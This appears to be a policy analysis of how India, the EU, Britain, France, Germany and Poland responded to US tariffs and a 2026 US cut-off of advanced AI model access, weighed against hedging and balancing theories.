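| 6 February 2026 | 18%, under a framework deal | Indian concessions |
| Late February 2026 | 10%, temporary | Replacement for tariffs a court had struck down |
| July 2026 | 10% | Forced labour |
| Proposed in November 2026 | Up to 25%, or 17% if India signs | Excess industrial capacity |

India promised a lot in return for the 18% tariff rate. According to the Ministry of Commerce & Industry's *United States-India Joint Statement* (2026), it would cut tariffs on all American industrial goods, remove import licences that held up American computer equipment, and cooperate on export controls. The two countries would also trade many more AI chips. India "intends" to buy $500 billion of American goods over five years, including energy, aircraft and technology. That would be $100 billion a year, more than twice what it bought from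 the United States in 2024. According to DGA Group's *U.S. and India Announce Framework for Interim Trade Agreement* (2026), Trump dropped the penalty over Russian oil the day the statement was issued, on condition that India stop buying the oil.

Two weeks later the US Supreme Court struck down the emergency tariffs, which removed most of the pressure on India. Outlook India's *Trump Administration Seeks Section 301 Loophole to Restore Tariffs* (2026) describes the uncertainty this created for the deal. India now faced a 10% tariff, lower than the rate it had made concessions to get. By July it had pulled back from signing, which Dhar finds surprising in *Why the India-US bilateral trade deal is on hold* (2026), given how eager India had been. The lower tariff is only a partial explanation, since India's competitors also benefited from the ruling. In early November the agreement was still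 unsigned, although the White House had listed it among Trump's achievements (IANS, *White House lists India among trade deals 'secured' by Trump*, 2026).

India slowed down after the pressure eased, which suggests that it had been yielding to that pressure rather than joining for profit. A state joining for profit should still have wanted the American market and American chips. But India's concessions were reversible, and most were intentions stated in a document that neither side had signed.

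In late November Washington renewed its pressure on India with a proposed 25% tariff. Dey (2026), in *U.S. tariff lever to push trade talks*, reports that the rate would be the second-highest among 14 economies, after Vietnam's, and would fall to 17% if India signed a trade deal. The United States objects to India's self-reliance campaign and manufacturing subsidies, and also to its exporters' dependence on Chinese inputs. India would find it hard to satisfy both objections, because the subsidies are partly meant to replace those inputs.

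### A summit for everyone and a club for some

In February 2026 India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, the first global AI summit in the Global South. More than 80 countries endorsed its declaration, including the United States and China. The United States had refused to sign the Paris summit's declaration a year earlier. The Delhi declaration was voluntary and contained few substantial commitments, which may be why both countries could accept it.

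India joined Pax Silica at the same summit, a month after the American ambassador announced that it would be invited. Bloomberg Government's *India Formally Joins US-Led Pact on Supply Chain Security* (2026) presents the signing as part of a reset after a turbulent year. Bhandari sees Pax Silica as a reversal of the diffusion rule because it promises trusted partners access to every layer of American AI. He also thinks the United States should assure its partners that it will not withdraw the technology arbitrarily.

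He wrote that in March. India's signature did not spare its citizens from the June cut-off.

### The response to the June cut-off

Politicians and entrepreneurs reacted at once. Tejasvi Surya, a ruling-party member of parliament, said there was "simply no alternative" to sovereign AI (Prokerala, *US AI curbs show need for India's sovereign AI*, 2026). *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* (Stan, 2026) describes calls to rely on open-source models and a proposal for a fund of $5 billion a year, about 20 times what the IndiaAI Mission spends annually.

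The government was more cautious. It asked NITI Aayog, its policy think tank, to find the gaps in India's AI strategy, and Kumar reports that the findings could lead to a larger mission or a new one. On 25 June, while the order against foreign users was still in force, S. Krishnan, the top civil servant at the information technology ministry, said at a Pax Silica meeting in Washington that India had asked how American technology could be a reliable source, because "we can't have abrupt cutoffs". According to *India Seeks US Assurance on AI Tech Access Reliability* (2026), he came away with an understanding that access would not be a problem for trusted partners.

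Hedging theory predicts a fallback, and a study and a verbal assurance do not amount to one. The semiconductor programme followed in July, but Bhandari had already discussed it in March, so the events of June cannot have caused it. A large new fund for Indian AI models that run essential services would be much better evidence of hedging.

### Whom is India hedging against?

India's AI policy could be a hedge between the United States and China, a hedge against the United States alone, or a way of balancing against China by relying on the United States.

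| Reading | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Hedging between the two | Better relations with Beijing since 2024; willingness to host a Chinese model | No Chinese chips or 5G equipment |
| Hedging against the United States | Indian models, a government computer, the request for assurances | American chips; much of it began for other reasons |
| Balancing China with American help | Restrictions since 2020, the Quad, Pax Silica | India resisted poor American terms |

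Under the coding questions, the first reading does not hold for most of the supply chain. India has no second supplier of advanced chips, and G42's planned supercomputer in India would not provide one because its chips are also American. India does have several alternative models, including Sarvam's and DeepSeek's, which would keep running on a server in Delhi if the United States cut off supply.

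India's concessions are mostly reversible, and nothing it has built reduces American power over anyone else. Its policy towards the United States is therefore a weak hedge, and one that is hard to distinguish from industrial policy. The IndiaAI Mission began more than two years before the cut-off, and a country with 22 official languages would probably want its own models even if it fully trusted Washington. Krishnan's remarks are the best clue to what India would do with guaranteed access. He spoke of using American models in public services, and his objection was to losing them suddenly.

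India's policy is best described as balancing China, with a small hedge against the United States. However, India held out against a 50% tariff for more than five months, which counts against this description because Walt would expect an ally that badly needed protection from a neighbour to accept poor terms from its protector. India has nuclear weapons and a very large army, so it needs American help against China less than Japan does. It can draw on American support without depending on it for survival, which is roughly the aim of strategic autonomy.

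### The comparison with South Korea and Singapore

Tran (2026) looks at diplomacy in *Brokerage in the Black Box* and reaches a different conclusion. The paper compares South Korea, Singapore and India as "technological swing states", which have real technical capacity and have not committed exclusively to Washington or Beijing. Tran argues that nobody can see inside advanced AI systems well enough to verify them, so governments rely on audits, certificates and agreed principles. In Tran's view, states that both sides trust can gain influence by supplying these.

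Tran classes only South Korea as a hedger. It sells more than half its chip exports to China while relying on the United States for defence, and it won American waivers that let Samsung and SK Hynix keep supplying their Chinese factories. Singapore aligns selectively, choosing different partners for different tasks. India is a "normative intermediary", a country that translates between rich and poor countries and changes what they argue about. Tran's main example is the 2023 G20 summit, where India moved the discussion of AI from security and precaution towards development.

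The evidence on India consists largely of summits, working groups and slogans such as "AI for All". The evidence on South Korea is fairly concrete by comparison, because one can check who got a waiver and when. Brooks and Wohlforth's warning about speeches applies to India, since a government gives up nothing by endorsing inclusive AI. The paper also has no case of a swing state that tried to broker and failed, so it cannot show how often the strategy works. Tran says that the paper offers no full causal theory and does not assume the three governments acted deliberately.

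The February summit, held after Tran wrote, gives the argument some support because India got the United States and China to endorse the same text. But India's influence over the declaration did not extend to access. The diffusion rule had placed South Korea in the first tier and India in the second, and in June the Commerce Department cut off both countries.

### Does the United States have to accommodate India?

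Yadav (2026), in *The fable lesson*, argues that India should use its market as leverage instead of building a frontier model, because no AI company can ignore that market. India has more AI users and developers than any country except the United States and China, and he cites a report that 41% of Indian workers use AI almost every day, compared with 19% of Americans.

India's users bring in relatively little revenue, however. Kumar cites figures from India's competition regulator that put the Indian AI market at $7.84 billion in 2025, or 3.2% of the $244 billion world market. The regulator's forecasts for 2031 imply the same share. In late 2025 OpenAI was giving Indians a free year of one of its paid plans. The companies clearly want these customers for the future, but they could not overrule the US government in June.

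Indian engineers are important to American AI laboratories, but they take jobs individually and their government cannot withdraw them. In September 2025 the United States put a $100,000 fee on new H-1B work visas, most of which go to Indians, so it was evidently willing to accept fewer of them. Data may be better leverage, because India could require companies to process it locally or restrict what leaves the country. Kumar reports that the next phase of the mission may move in that direction. But in the February statement India also promised to address burdensome barriers to digital trade, and the United States may consider such rules to be barriers.

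The oil penalty is the most direct test of India's bargaining power. Trump penalised India for buying Russian oil but not China, which bought more. China could retaliate by withholding rare earths that American factories need. India controlled nothing comparable, and its large market protected it less than control of such a supply would have.

Simón and Figiaconi's argument about hedgers that great powers dare not lose also applies less well to India than the country's size suggests. The United States would suffer badly if India joined China, but India is very unlikely to do that while Chinese and Indian troops face each other across the Himalayas. Shutting out Chinese suppliers protected India from China but weakened its bargaining position with the United States. Washington can make concessions that require little sacrifice, such as an invitation to Pax Silica or early access to a model,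 while pressing hard on tariffs.

Tariffs give the United States a lot of leverage over India. India sold it about $87 billion of goods in 2024, so cutting the proposed tariff from 25% to 17% could be worth up to $7 billion a year, compared with roughly $250 million a year for the IndiaAI Mission. Business Standard's *India-US deal may be inked after Washington settles its tariff framework* (2026) reported in mid-November that Washington had promised India an advantage over its competitors. After the 25% proposal, India's junior foreign minister called the possible cut to 17% a significant achievement (Hindustan Times' *Excellent trade deal with US* (2026)). American officials will hold hearings on the rate from 25 January 2027. If they grant the lower rate before India signs the trade deal, India has more leverage than its record since 2025 suggests.

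## European governments

On 17 January 2026 President Trump announced tariffs on eight European allies that opposed an American takeover of Greenland, a self-governing part of the Kingdom of Denmark. The eight were Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and Britain. *Trump escalates dispute over Greenland by targeting European allies with tariffs* (Kohut, Maślanka and Menkiszak, 2026) describes the tariffs as a response to the allies' decision to send troops to the island. The rates were to be 10% from 1 February and 25% from 1 June, unless the United States could buy all of Greenland, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026).

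The crisis lasted less than a week. Trump said at Davos that he would not use force, then dropped his tariff threat after he and NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, agreed on the outline of an Arctic security deal (Euronews, 2026). Chatham House's *Trump's Davos speech backed off escalation in Greenland* (2026) stresses that he withdrew the threat only "for now".

*The end of the Turnberry truce* (2026), from the think tank Bruegel, says there could hardly be a clearer case of economic coercion than Trump's pressure on the European Union, and that he was trying to divide the bloc. The European Parliament suspended work on a trade deal with the United States, and governments discussed retaliatory tariffs on €93 billion of American goods. French president Emmanuel Macron wanted to use the Anti-Coercion Instrument, a 2023 law that lets the EU restrict trade, investment and access to public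 contracts when another country puts economic pressure on it. The EU used neither the tariffs nor the law.

Walt's theory implies that allies treated this way should work harder to become independent, unless a neighbour is more dangerous. For Europeans, whether Russia is the greater danger depends on how close they are to it.

### How much money is behind AI independence?

The EU's largest AI project is a plan for up to seven "gigafactories", or very large AI data centres. The European Commission announced it in February 2025, 11 months before the Greenland crisis, and called for bids on 30 July 2026, seven weeks after the cut-off. Four sites would have at least 75,000 advanced AI chips each and three would have at least 100,000 each, according to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026). Together, the seven would have at least 600,000 chips, as many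 as Saudi Arabia's Humain said it would buy.

The announced cost is €30 billion, of which €20 billion would come from private investors. But Open Future found only about €1 billion of firm EU money, which member states are expected to match. The rest of the public money depends on the EU's next long-term budget, which starts in 2028 and needs every member's agreement. The public share will be a promise to buy computing time, so governments will pay little until the sites are running.

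| Programme | Announced | Firm public money | Progress by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU gigafactories | €30 billion | About €1 billion from the EU, plus matching national money | No builders chosen |
| EU AI Factories (smaller centres) | €2.6 billion | Not separately stated | 19 sites selected in 16 countries |
| EU sovereignty package | €420 billion or more in targets | Mostly none yet | Laws still under negotiation |

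Bids for the gigafactories were originally due on 12 November 2026. The agency running the tender has since moved the deadline for one part of it to February 2027 so that governments can finish their budgets (EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026)). Brookings calculates that the planned public contribution fell from €20 billion to €10 billion over 18 months. That period included Greenland and the cut-off, so the drop is the opposite of what Walt's theory predicts.

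The €420 billion comes from the Technological Sovereignty Package, which the Commission published on 3 June 2026, nine days before the cut-off. Open Future's *European Technological Sovereignty Package* (2026) describes the package's headline figures as mostly targets for money the Commission hopes to attract: €120 billion for chips, €200 billion for data centres by 2036 and €100 billion for cloud, AI and gigafactories. The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, justified the package almost exactly as a hedger would, citing the danger of depending on others for the technology that hospitals and power grids need (European Commission's *Commission proposes tech sovereignty package to strengthen Europe's digital autonomy and resilience* (2026)).

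**The cloud and AI law.** The package includes a proposed Cloud and AI Development Act, which would sort public services by how much protection from foreign control they need. Großwald's *European Commission Tables Cloud and AI Development Act, Ring-Fencing Defence Procurement* sets out four levels:

1. The infrastructure is in the EU.
2. The supplier can show that it is independent of other countries.
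3. Europeans own and control the supplier, whose staff must also meet EU criteria.
4. The supplier controls its whole supply chain, and no other country can interfere.

According to Open Future's *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026), about 70% of public-sector activity would need only level 1, and only about 1%, including defence, would need level 4. Level 1 would have been useless in June, because the American order covered foreigners wherever the model was running. Open Future also says that level 2 still allows arrangements with the big American cloud companies, and that the test ignores hardware. A French-owned data centre full of Nvidia chips could therefore pass. The law was still a proposal in mid-November, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026).

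**Mistral**, a French company, comes closest in Europe to building frontier models. In September 2025 ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines, became its largest shareholder by investing €1.3 billion, more than the EU has firmly committed to the gigafactories. Many of Mistral's models are open-weight, so they could serve as a fallback. But Brookings notes that Mistral increasingly relies on Nvidia's chips and on Microsoft for financing and customers.

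After the cut-off, French leaders called on their government to speed up its support for Mistral (The Next Web, *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban*, 2026). Politicians as different as Gabriel Attal, of Macron's party, and the Dutch far-right leader Geert Wilders made similar calls (Shamir, *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe*, 2026). Such calls are easy to make, so government spending would be better evidence of how these countries are responding.

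### Moves towards the United States

In August 2025, five months before the Greenland crisis, the EU said in a joint trade statement with the United States that it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips (European Commission, 2025). The whole gigafactory plan, including buildings and power connections, is worth about $34 billion at the exchange rate used by the broadcaster DW (2026). Even if all of that money went to American chips, the EU would fall short of $40 billion.

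The same chip purchase serves both policies. The Commission has signed letters of intent with three American companies, AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm, to supply the gigafactories, according to european.cloud (2026). Brussels can tell voters that the chips support European independence, while telling Washington that buying them fulfils its promise.

The EU also said it would adopt American-style security rules to prevent "technology leakage to destinations of concern", which the South China Morning Post takes to mean China. These rules could matter more than the purchases, because they would give the United States some say over who uses the chips after Europe has bought them. The German Marshall Fund (2025) notes that none of these commitments is legally binding. EU governments gave the trade deal final approval in June 2026, according to SEMI Europe's *June EU Policy Brief* (2026).

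**Did the EU weaken its AI law for the United States?** The EU's AI Act was due to impose its main rules on high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants, on 2 August 2026. An amendment has postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products (Leaseurope (2026)). In November 2025 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had offered lower steel tariffs if the EU rolled back its digital rules. The Commission's Teresa Ribera refused, saying the rulebook was "not up for negotiation" (Bloomberg's *EU Rejects US Demand to Ease Tech Rules for Lower Steel Tariffs* (2025)).

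But the Commission had already proposed the delay when Lutnick made that offer. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, the rules were delayed because companies needed technical standards that were not ready. European companies, including ASML and Mistral, had also lobbied for a pause. And in December 2025 the Commission fined Elon Musk's social network X €120 million under a different digital law, despite American warnings. American pressure may have made the delay easier to agree on, but the EU would probably have delayed the rules anyway.

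On 27 March 2026 France blocked the Commission from negotiating the EU's entry into Pax Silica, an American-led supply-chain group (Agence Europe's *France requests more time to authorise European Commission*). France said seven other governments had taken the same position, objecting that the Americans refused to negotiate the text (Agence Europe's *France disputes that it is only EU country behind postponement* (2026)). The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica* reports that France described the pact as an attempt to colonise Europe.

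On 3 June, the day the Commission published its sovereignty package, member states approved EU participation in the US-led Pax Silica initiative "without discussion", according to Agence Europe's *Member States approve EU participation in US 'Pax silica' initiative* (2026). Nine days later, the United States cut off foreign users. The EU joined anyway, with Germany and the Netherlands, at a summit in Washington on 23 June (Stratfor's *Brussels Joins U.S.-Led Pax Silica Alliance* (2026)), while the cutoff order was still in force. Verfassungsblog's *Binding Without Debating* (2026) complains that the European Parliament did not debate the decision first and that no assessment of the consequences was published.

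### Britain's technology deal

Britain tried to secure its place before the EU did, and on its own. During Trump's state visit in September 2025, the British and American governments signed a Tech Prosperity Deal covering AI, quantum computing and nuclear energy. American companies announced £31 billion of investment alongside it, mostly for AI infrastructure. The deal was an informal memorandum that depended on "substantive progress" in wider trade talks (IT Pro's *UK’s ‘Tech Prosperity Deal' with US hits rocky ground*).

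The United States suspended its technology deal with Britain three months later. American officials were frustrated by Britain's online safety rules, food standards and digital services tax, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US pauses US$40bil technology deal with Britain* (2025). The tax takes 2% of what large search engines, social networks and online marketplaces earn from British users, and raises about £800 million a year. Talks resumed in February 2026, a few weeks after the Greenland dispute, but stalled over the tax and online safety. *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026) describes how companies have since abandoned some of the investments.

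Britain has so far kept both its digital tax and the safety rules, although Trump has threatened 100% tariffs on countries that introduce digital taxes. In August the government of Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in 2026, said it was willing to discuss the tax. A state joining purely for profit would probably have given up £800 million a year in tax revenue for £31 billion of data centres by now, although that revenue goes to the Treasury and American companies would have owned the investment.

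Britain's loyalty did not win it an exemption from the order in June. Downing Street asked the White House for one and was told there was "zero chance", The Next Web reports. Three months later the two countries' defence ministries set up a partnership on AI and autonomous systems, partly to protect critical infrastructure (Business Quarter's *UK-US AI partnership targets critical infrastructure* (2026)). Britain has also sought closer technology ties with its neighbours. In October it announced an "Industrial Tech Corridor" with Germany to connect AI companies with manufacturers such as Bosch and Siemens (Woollacott (2026), in *UK and Germany target deeper tech collaboration with expanded deal*). The only sum attached to the German deal is about €20 million, for quantum research. A digital partnership with the EU was under discussion in November, according to Shepherd (2026), in *UK-EU ‘digital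 partnership’ proposals welcomed by industry stakeholders*.

### Did policy follow the threat?

| Policy | Origin | Between Greenland and the cut-off | From the cut-off to November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU gigafactories | February 2025 | No call for bids | Call for bids in July, with less public money than first planned |
| EU cloud and AI law | Recommended in 2024 | Proposed on 3 June | Still under negotiation |
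| Delay to the AI Act | Proposed in November 2025 | Negotiated | Published in July |
| EU entry into Pax Silica | Early 2026 | France delays it, then all agree | Signed in June |
| UK–US technology deal | September 2025, suspended that December | Talks resume | Unsettled, but a new defence AI partnership |

Almost everything that might count as balancing or hedging began before January 2026. Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, recommended the cloud and AI law in a September 2024 report on European competitiveness, before Trump's re-election. His main concern was growth.

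One could object that the threat predates the Greenland tariffs. In January 2025, a month before the Commission announced the gigafactories, Trump refused to rule out taking Greenland by force, and in March the United States briefly stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine. Some of the 2025 plans may have been responses to those events. It's also too early to expect much spending in response to the cut-off, since a government that decided in June to build a data centre would have made little progress by December.

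Governments' quickest responses to Greenland were easy to reverse, and governments mostly reversed them. The Parliament resumed work on the trade deal, and France allowed Pax Silica to proceed. This fits a weak form of Walt's theory. Coercion produced some soft balancing, which faded once the coercion stopped, but no visible increase in funding for AI independence.

The Greenland crisis did not push Europe towards China either. On 20 January, in the middle of the crisis, the Commission proposed making telecoms companies remove equipment from high-risk suppliers, a category aimed mainly at Huawei. The Chinese academic Huang Ping nevertheless argues that European tech sovereignty may be an "illusion", and that Beijing should use Trump's behaviour to make its own products indispensable to middle powers (Wang (2026), in *EU tech sovereignty may be ‘illusion’ as China, US dominate AI*).

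### Carney's case for acting together

The best-known argument for a joint response came from Canada. In a speech at Davos on 20 January 2026, while the Greenland tariffs were pending, Prime Minister Mark Carney told middle powers that the old international order was not coming back. He argued that a country that negotiates alone with a hegemon does so from weakness and ends up competing with others to be the most accommodating. Sharing the cost of resilience, he said, would be cheaper than each country building its own fortress. On AI, he wanted democracies to cooperate so that they would not have to choose between "hegemons and hyperscalers", the latter being the giant cloud companies.

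Carney's argument supports external balancing, or at least hedging jointly with other states. He also described the collective-action problem that makes joint AI projects fragile, but he proposed no way to solve it in his speech. He preferred flexible coalitions with different members for different issues, which states can leave as easily as they join.

Canada has since made several agreements with Europeans. It had signed a memorandum on AI with the EU in December 2025, before the Greenland dispute, and in February 2026 it launched a "Sovereign Technology Alliance" with Germany. On 4 June it published a C$2.3 billion (US$1.6 billion) AI strategy, and one of the strategy's pillars is a Canadian sovereign AI foundation. Carney visited Europe in September, a trip that *As Trump's America goes it alone on AI* (McElroy, 2026) linked to the idea that middle powers need a way around American AI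 policy. None of these agreements commits its members to pay for a frontier model.

The more ambitious plans with Japan are still proposals. Brookings suggests that a few governments and companies start by investing in Noetra, the Japanese project for robot and factory models, and promise to buy what it makes. It attributes Airbus's success to one company having a budget, responsibility for delivering aircraft, and firm orders from customers. Gaia-X, a project for a European data and cloud network, had a standards association and little capital, and never produced a competitor to the American cloud companies. Most of the agreements signed since Davos look more like Gaia-X.

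### Why ASML is a poor weapon

Europe controls one step in chipmaking that American AI cannot do without. Chipmakers print the smallest circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML makes the machines for this. TSMC uses them to make Nvidia's most advanced chips. In each machine, a laser heats about 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second until they give off the light, and mirrors made by the German company Zeiss focus it onto silicon. The newest machines cost more than €350 million each.

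If the Netherlands stopped exporting chipmaking machines, existing ones would keep printing chips. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chipmaker has 100 machines and plans to add 20 this year. A one-year ban would leave it with 100 instead of 120, or about 17% less capacity than planned. A ban on new machines would therefore work too slowly to be a good response to a cut-off that takes effect within hours. Withdrawing the engineers and spare parts that keep old machines running would do damage sooner.

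Most of the machines that matter for AI are in Taiwan and South Korea, so a ban aimed at Washington would also hurt two other American allies first, and then every European company that buys their chips. A ban on sales to the United States alone would mostly affect Intel, Micron and TSMC's Arizona factories, and leave the main source of AI chips untouched.

The United States could retaliate more quickly. ASML makes its light sources in San Diego, at a company it bought in 2013. Washington could cut off those parts, which would halt production of ASML's machines.

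It isn't clear who in Europe would decide whether to restrict exports. The Dutch government issues the export licences, and the Netherlands would bear most of the loss if its largest technology company lost sales. France can't order a ban, even if it wants one. Under the Anti-Coercion Instrument, a weighted majority of EU governments could in principle approve export restrictions over Dutch objections, but the EU has never used that law.

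ASML is more useful to the Netherlands as a deterrent against extreme American pressure than as something to withhold. An American president who severely damaged the Netherlands would also do some damage to the American chip supply. This gives the Dutch some protection, though it did not spare them from the Greenland tariff threat or the June cut-off.

### Five governments, five answers

The coding questions give different results for each government. The last column is largely a guess.

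| | Who could switch its AI off? | What did it concede? | Second supplier? | Effect | If access were guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU institutions | The US, for new chips and closed models | Chip purchases, security rules, Pax Silica | Mistral and open models, but no chips | Lower exposure, mostly on paper | Keep building, for growth |
| France | The US, for new chips; not Mistral's open models | Little beyond the EU's concessions | Mistral | Lower exposure | Keep building |
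| Germany | The US, for most systems | Its own signature on Pax Silica | Some | Slightly lower exposure | Probably build less |
| Britain | The US | Little on tax and safety so far | Small | Little change | Take the access |
| Poland | The US | Little | Small Polish models | Little change | Take the access |

**France** comes closest to leash-slipping. Its armed forces have an agreement to use Mistral's models, announced in early January 2026, days before the tariff threat. Later that month the government said that by 2027 it would replace American video-call software across the civil service with a French product it had been testing for a year. As with its nuclear weapons, France would very likely do these things even if it trusted Washington completely. But it still depends on foreign chips, and it has welcomed large Emirati and American investments in data centres.

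**Germany** is hedging rather cautiously. Deutsche Telekom has opened an AI centre in Munich with about 10,000 Nvidia chips, which could run an open-weight model if American ones became unavailable. German public bodies are also due to get OpenAI's models through the German software company SAP, in German data centres that use Microsoft's technology, but an American order could stop that service. Germany decided to join Pax Silica separately from the EU during the cut-off, which suggests that it saw the order as a risk to manage rather than a threat.

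Britain leans furthest towards bandwagoning. It sought American investment before the United States had threatened it over AI, which suggests it was motivated by gain rather than fear. Its refusal to trade away the digital tax counts against that label, as does the unit it has set up to invest up to £500 million in British AI, although that sum is under 2% of what American companies promised in 2025.

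**Poland** was not on Trump's tariff list, having sent no troops to Greenland. It spends about 4.5% of its national income on defence, the highest share in NATO, and hosts around 10,000 American soldiers. Polish researchers have released open models called Bielik and PLLuM, and Poland takes part in the EU's AI Factories. But Microsoft's 2025 plan to spend 2.8 billion zloty (about $700 million) on Polish data centres is larger than any of these AI projects. Poland's AI policy is mostly a by-product of balancing against Russia, with a small hedge that may come as much from wanting models that work well in Polish as from doubts about Washington.

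The term "hedging" overstates what the EU institutions have done. They have announced a fallback, but nearly all of its hardware would come from the country it is meant to guard against.

### Too divided, or too afraid of Russia?

In *Unanswered Threats* (2004), Schweller argued that a state underbalances when it fails to act, or acts inefficiently, against a dangerous aggressor that it cannot appease. He traced this to domestic politics. Leaders may disagree about whether a threat exists or how to respond, and may be split into rival factions. Society may be divided too, or the government may be too close to losing power to ask for sacrifices. Britain and France in the 1930s are his best-known examples.

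Much of this seems to apply to Europe today. France has had no parliamentary majority since 2024 and has gone through several prime ministers. Brookings describes member states competing over where to put the computers, whose company should lead and who should pay. Late national budgets have delayed the tender for the gigafactories.

A simpler explanation is that Europeans don't want to annoy the United States because they need it to protect them from Russia. In a joint statement on 20 November 2026, ten months after the dispute over Greenland, EU and British leaders called Russia a "long-term threat" and NATO the foundation of collective defence for Britain and the 23 EU members in the alliance (Council of the European Union, *Joint Statement of the European Union and the United Kingdom*, 2026).

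If Europe accommodates the United States only because it is divided, the most united countries should do the most to escape American control, wherever they are. If it does so out of fear of Russia, the countries nearest Russia should be the most accommodating. The record fits fear of Russia better. Finland and Sweden were both on Trump's tariff list, yet The Next Web reports that they signed Pax Silica before the EU did. France, which has its own nuclear weapons and is far from Russia, objected the loudest despite its chaotic politics. Poland is also divided, with a president and prime minister from rival camps, but still spends heavily to defend against Russia.

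The EU's defence programme supports the same conclusion. In 2025 the same 27 governments agreed on €150 billion in loans for weapons about ten weeks after the Commission proposed them. Loans are easier to agree on than grants, but the agreement is still good evidence that the EU can act when its members share a view, as they do about Russia but not about the United States.

Schweller counts disagreement about a threat as a cause of underbalancing, but calling it that assumes the threat is real and the doubters are wrong. The United States dropped its tariffs within days and ended the June order after 18 days. A government that treats this as a risk that justifies some precautions is not obviously making the mistake of the 1930s. Whether Europe is underbalancing depends on what Washington does next, so nobody can yet say with much confidence.

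Fear of losing protection doesn't explain everything. The gigafactories will run on American chips, which the EU has told Washington it wants to buy, so building them quickly would not offend Washington. Yet this is where funding is scarcest. Rearmament against Russia may be part of the reason, because it competes with data centres for money. But €1 billion is a small sum for the EU, and the disputes over who hosts the gigafactories and who pays for them are more about jobs than defence. Division among European governments seems to explain why Europe is slow to build even what the United States would gladly supply. The negotiations over the 2028–2034 budget will show how much a cut-off has reduced that division.
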